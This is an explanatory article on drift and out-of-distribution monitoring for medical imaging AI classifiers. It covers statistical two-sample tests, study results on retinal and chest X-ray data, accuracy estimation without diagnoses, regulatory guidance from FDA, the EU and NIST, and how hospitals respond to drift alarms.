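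Comparing batches doesn't replace checking single images. One knee film among 500 chest films hardly changes the batch average, and a drift alarm doesn't show which patients need a second look.

### A two-sample test, step by step

The hospital or manufacturer first chooses a reference window, usually several hundred or a few thousand images like those used to validate the classifier. The software compares it with a recent window, such as the latest 500 images. To do this, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be the network's features or the classifier's outputs. The software then measures how much the two windows differ, often using one of three common statistics.

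**A classifier-based test** trains a new network to tell reference images from recent ones, using part of each window. It then applies the network to the remaining images:

t = average logit for "recent" in the recent window − average logit for "recent" in the reference window

If the reference and recent windows don't differ, the network can't tell them apart better than chance, and t is close to 0. The test doesn't need diagnoses, because its only labels are "reference" and "recent".

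**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares the similarity of images within each window with their similarity across windows:

MMD² = average similarity within reference + average similarity within recent − 2 × average similarity across windows

A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/2σ), where d is the distance between two images' features and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose each image has one feature, σ is 1, the reference values are 0 and 1, and the recent values are 2 and 3. The similarity within each window is 0.61 and the average similarity between windows is 0.22, so MMD² is 0.77. MMD can also detect changes that leave the average feature value the same. If every reference value is 5, and half the recent values are 0 and half are 10, the averages match but the MMD is large.

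**Tests on outputs** use the classifier's probabilities. For each label, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of images below each probability in the two windows and finds the largest gap. If 60% of reference films but only 45% of recent films have a pneumonia probability below 0.10, the gap is at least 0.15. With five labels, the software runs five tests and raises an alarm if any p-value is 0.01 or less, to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With 500 films in each window, a gap above about 0.10 is enough to trigger an alarm.

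The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. For the first two statistics, the software estimates it by shuffling. Suppose the reference values are 1, 2 and 3 and the recent values are 4, 5 and 6, so the averages differ by 3. There are 20 ways to divide these six values into two groups of three, and two of them give a difference of 3 in either direction. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is too high for an alarm at the usual cut-off of 0.05, even though the windows don't overlap at all. Real windows can be divided in far too many ways to try them all, so the software tries a random selection, such as 999:

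p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + 999)

If 12 shuffles reach the real value, p is 0.013 and the alarm sounds.

### Repeated tests and slow windows

A cut-off of 0.05 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the hospital runs the test. A daily test would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and a monthly test would have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The hospital could divide the cut-off by the number of tests in a year, but for a weekly test that gives 0.05/52, or 0.00096, and 999 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.001. The software would need more shuffles, and the stricter cut-off would also miss more real changes.

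Control charts, which factories have long used, are designed for repeated checks. The hospital plots one figure a day, such as the average OOD score, and raises an alarm when the figure falls outside a range calculated from ordinary days. With limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, an unchanged process gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested this approach on simulated streams of 100 images a day for 60 days. It detected two large changes, one from adult to child chest X-rays and the other from one public X-ray collection to another.

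Drift monitoring also takes time, because the window of recent images has to fill up. A department that takes 400 chest films a day collects 500 in just over a day, but one that does 20 heart MRI scans a day needs 25 days. If the scanner changes halfway through that period, only half the scans in the window come from after the change.

### Detection rates on retinal images

Koch and colleagues measured how many images tests for shift need. They used 130,486 photographs of the retina from 31,805 patients in California, and a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The classifier's sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 0.50, in an ethnic group with only 261 test images, to 0.79 in another, so a change in a clinic's patients could change the share of cases it misses.

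They simulated a shift by filling the recent window with only one kind of patient or image. The table gives the share of shifts detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. Both tests had already been trained on 1,000 images from each side.

| Recent window contains only | Test | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye conditions | Classifier-based | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
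| | MMD | 26% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | Classifier-based | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| | MMD | 34% | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| The lowest acceptable image quality | Classifier-based | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| | MMD | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | Classifier-based | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| | MMD | 9% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

The classifier-based test at first did no better than chance on the change to women only, but it reached 79% after training on 30,000 images. The other tests never detected this change reliably, and doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph either. The test on the classifier's outputs caught every shift involving patients with other eye conditions, using as few as 100 images. It is quicker to set up because it needs no training on recent images, but it was weaker on most other shifts.

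A shift towards a small ethnic group was easier to detect than a shift towards Latin American patients, who already made up 70% of the images. All three tests also detected a change to photographs too poor to interpret, and two of them did so with only 50 test images. A single-image detector might have caught that change too, because the reference window contained no such photographs.

These conditions are favourable because the whole recent window changed at once. Detection rates fell when Koch and colleagues added only some extra low-quality images. The classifier-based test also needs recent images for training, so reaching the detection rates reported for 500 images takes 1,500. A clinic that takes 30 photographs a day would need 50 days to collect them.

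### A real change that left the AUROC alone

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift in 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The period included the first wave of COVID-19, which changed what the X-rays showed, while patients with other conditions stayed away. A combined test on image features and classifier outputs detected the start and end of the first wave, with a delay, but the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings it classified, hardly changed.

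Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect changes in the images. But the stable AUROC doesn't show that the classifier handled COVID-19 cases well, because it covered 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19, and software had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports. In a separate test with simulated changes of hospital site, the scores for individual findings changed more than the averages.

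To detect the shift caused by COVID-19, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. The earlier period also moves forward, so a lasting change is eventually present in both periods and the alarm stops. A slow change might never trigger the alarm. They also didn't correct for repeated testing, so a single p-value below 0.05 in their series would be weak evidence of a shift if the date of the pandemic weren't known.

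In simulations of smaller shifts with windows of 4,000 images, the results depended heavily on the type of patient. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With windows of only 500 images, the test never detected extra male patients, even when they replaced half of the images.

A drift alarm can still help a hospital that regularly checks its classifier against diagnoses. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that samples 90 men and 10 women each month because that is its mix of patients. Suppose the classifier is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, for an overall error rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly sample still gives 9.2% because it still has 90 men and 10 women. The hospital would learn from the alarm that its patients had changed and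 that it should change its sample to match.

### Alarms when no answer has changed

A drift test can also raise an alarm over a change that leaves the classifier's outputs exactly the same. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built such changes using two public chest X-ray classifiers with the same design, one trained on films from CheXpert and the other on films from MIMIC-CXR. Each classifier turns a film into 1,024 features, which a final layer combines into 18 outputs.

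The final layer computes z = Wh + b, where h is the list of features, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Any change δ with Wδ = 0 alters the features but leaves every output the same. For example, if a single output is the sum of two features, changing them from (3, 2) to (4, 1) still gives 5. To find such a change in the real classifiers, Badea and colleagues took a direction v in which the features normally vary a lot and removed the part that affects the outputs:

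v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

Here ⁺ marks a generalised inverse, which works even when some rows of W are redundant. Seven of the 18 outputs had weights of almost zero, so the outputs depended on only 11 independent combinations of features. The other 1,013 directions had no effect on the outputs. Badea and colleagues added changes of three sizes to the features in each of the six classifiers, and no output moved by more than about 0.00000000000004.

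They also altered the films themselves in 30 ways, using ten types of change, each at three strengths. The types included brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a blank patch in the middle. One MMD test monitored 64 numbers that summarised the features, and another monitored the outputs for five findings. Each test compared windows of 200 films and used 999 shuffles.

| Change | Alarms from features | Alarms from outputs |
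|---|---|---|
| None (new, unaltered films) | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Altered films (30 conditions, two classifiers) | 58 of 60 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Features altered, all outputs the same | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Features altered to raise all five outputs | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The six alarms in the third row were correct because the features had changed, but investigating them could not have uncovered any new errors. In the last row, the output test missed half of the changes designed to alter the outputs, so the absence of an alarm from that test doesn't prove that the answers are unaffected.

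The tests on altered films show that ordinary changes usually shift the features partly in directions that affect the classifier's five outputs and partly in directions that don't. In a typical condition, about 13% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that affect the outputs. A change in a random direction would be expected to have only 0.5% there, so the alterations did tend to affect the classifier. But the other 87% had no effect on the outputs, so most of what the feature test could detect was irrelevant to the classifier's answers.

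#### Limits of the experiment

Badea and colleagues had set a minimum average AUROC of 0.75 in advance, but the two classifiers reached only 0.733 and 0.714 on these films, which came from a third collection. They kept the classifiers anyway, disclosed the decision and limited their claims to what the monitors measure. Weak classifiers don't undermine the result with unchanged outputs, because that result follows from the algebra. But they could affect the results about harm, since a better classifier might have more accuracy to lose.

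An additional experiment used two other networks, with average AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772. The feature test again raised an alarm for all six changes that left the outputs the same, while the output test raised an alarm for none of them. However, Badea and colleagues planned this experiment after the main one and used the same films.

The 30 conditions are software effects rather than real changes of scanner, hospital or patient mix. A different selection of conditions would change the 97% and 52%. The feature test also missed all six versions of a change that the researchers placed entirely outside the 64 numbers it monitors.

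### Working out what has changed

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If pneumonia has become more common because it is winter, a simple adjustment to the classifier's probabilities may be enough, but the same adjustment could make them worse if a new scanner has changed the images. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) therefore try to distinguish between prevalence shift (a change in how common each class is), covariate shift (a change in the images) and a mixture of the two.

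The two kinds of test complemented each other. The output test was best at detecting prevalence shifts, while feature tests detected fewer than half of them on average. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while feature tests detected at least 80% unless the network was untrained. The output test also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients.

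Feature tests worked best with a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels and so is less likely than a diagnostic network to discard traces of the scanner or the patient's sex. With self-supervised networks, the tests detected 85% of the changes in sex ratio using 250 films and all of them using 1,000. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well as those trained on medical images, so a hospital might not have to train its own.

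To identify the type of shift, the software first estimates from the outputs how common each class has become. Suppose 10% of the reference films show pneumonia, and the estimate for the recent films is 20%. The software draws a new reference sample with 20% pneumonia and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the cause was a change in prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, which is called covariate shift, and the software also compares the outputs. It reports both prevalence shift and covariate shift if the outputs differed before the adjustment but not after it. Otherwise it reports covariate shift alone.

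With 500 recent images, this procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts. It correctly identified 89% of covariate shifts caused by a change of scanner or image source, using 500 images or 250 mammography exams. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and the procedure got 85% of them right with 1,000 images. Roschewitz and colleagues created all of these shifts by resampling public collections, so the change was complete when the test began.

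The procedure doesn't distinguish covariate shifts caused by the scanner from those caused by the patients, though records of each patient's age and each image's scanner would often identify the cause. The procedure also has no category for a disease that isn't among the classifier's labels. It would classify an outbreak of a new lung disease as one of the three types of shift, and a hospital that mistook the outbreak for an increase in pneumonia would apply the wrong remedy.

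### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Hospitals mainly want to know whether the classifier is making more errors, but the correct diagnoses may arrive weeks later or not at all. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the classifier's outputs alone. The simplest one averages the probability the classifier gives its top answer for each image. If these probabilities are reliable and average 90%, about 90% of the answers should be right.

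This estimate fails when confidence and accuracy change separately. The surgical classifier in OpenMIBOOD had an average confidence of 94% when it labelled unfamiliar robotic instruments as graspers, so the method would have estimated that 94% of those labels were correct.

Badea and colleagues tested whether the size of a shift can predict how much worse a classifier performs. Their main measure was the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). If the classifier gives a 70% probability to a finding that is present, that film scores 0.09. They fitted each prediction on one classifier, then tested it on the other, using a type of alteration left out of the fitting.

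| Basis for the prediction | Average error in predicting the Brier rise |
|---|---|
| Change in the average probabilities | 0.0068 |
| Always guessing the average rise | 0.0148 |
| Change in the average features | 0.0153 |
| MMD on the features | 0.0164 |

The change in average probabilities halved the error, while the feature measures were no better than guessing. For the fall in AUROC, however, MMD on the features cut the error by 43% compared with guessing, while the change in average probabilities made it 63% worse. This may be partly because raising every probability can worsen the Brier score but leave the order of the films, and so the AUROC, unchanged. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error it wants to predict before it chooses a monitor.

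A more ambitious method trains a second model to predict the error on each film. In this experiment, that model explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors for the two classifiers, so its warnings were poor. Badea and colleagues say this version was too weak to count against the method, which other researchers have combined with guarantees on false alarms under repeated testing. They also cite research on estimating how many findings a chest X-ray classifier misses and how many it wrongly reports. Those estimates failed under some controlled shifts.

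### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It suggests that a manufacturer's monitoring plan could cover changes in patients, disease prevalence, input data and how people use the device. It also mentions corrupted data, such as missing values and duplicate records. The monitoring section doesn't call for an OOD detector, a particular drift test or a minimum AUROC.

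The guidance is not binding. For devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a device already on the market, FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in the application. For higher-risk devices, it can make such a plan a condition of approval. Binding rules do require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a classifier that slowly gets worse may not produce an obvious event of that kind.

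FDA has placed the final version on the second-priority list in its guidance agenda, and MedTech Dive reported that the agency's device centre still planned to issue it. The agency has also asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, with comments due by December 1, 2025, according to Yoo and Bailey in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

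Another FDA guidance, finalized in August 2025, makes nonbinding recommendations for predetermined change control plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer can use such a plan to get approval in advance for specified changes it may need to make after finding a problem. These could include retraining the classifier on images from new scanners.

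In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, correct problems and keep their assessment of benefits and risks up to date. Koch and colleagues propose drift tests as one way to do this, not as a legal requirement. The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring of high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and is mostly about generative AI. It lists unsolved problems instead of setting a standard. These include detecting drift, the lack of reliable correct answers to check against, and the lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods.

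### When the alarm sounds

Hospitals have little published guidance on what to do after detecting drift. Kore and colleagues called in 2024 for institutions to set out these steps. In 2025, a participant in the NIST workshops still found it "unclear" what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

Koch and colleagues describe the process that a manufacturer in the EU follows after an alarm. The manufacturer investigates the cause, checks whether the device is still being used as intended and whether accuracy could have fallen, and updates its risk assessment. If it decides a correction is necessary, it makes one and informs the authorities. Many alarms should end without a correction. The manufacturer needs access to the hospital's images to run the test, but the hospital is more likely to know about a change such as a newly installed scanner.

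Badea and colleagues recommend different responses to different alarms. If the features have changed but the outputs haven't, staff should check scanner settings, image processing, and whether films are going to the right software, but shouldn't withdraw the classifier on that evidence alone. Extra human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version should wait for a change in the outputs, evidence from diagnoses, or a rule agreed in advance. Such a rule is useful for a new scanner because the output test can miss changes and diagnoses take time. For example, radiologists could read all films from the new machine without relying on the classifier until the hospital has tested it on a labelled sample.

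The hospital needs about 680 films with confirmed diagnoses from before the change and another 680 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. To detect the same fall in sensitivity, it needs that many films showing the disease from each period.
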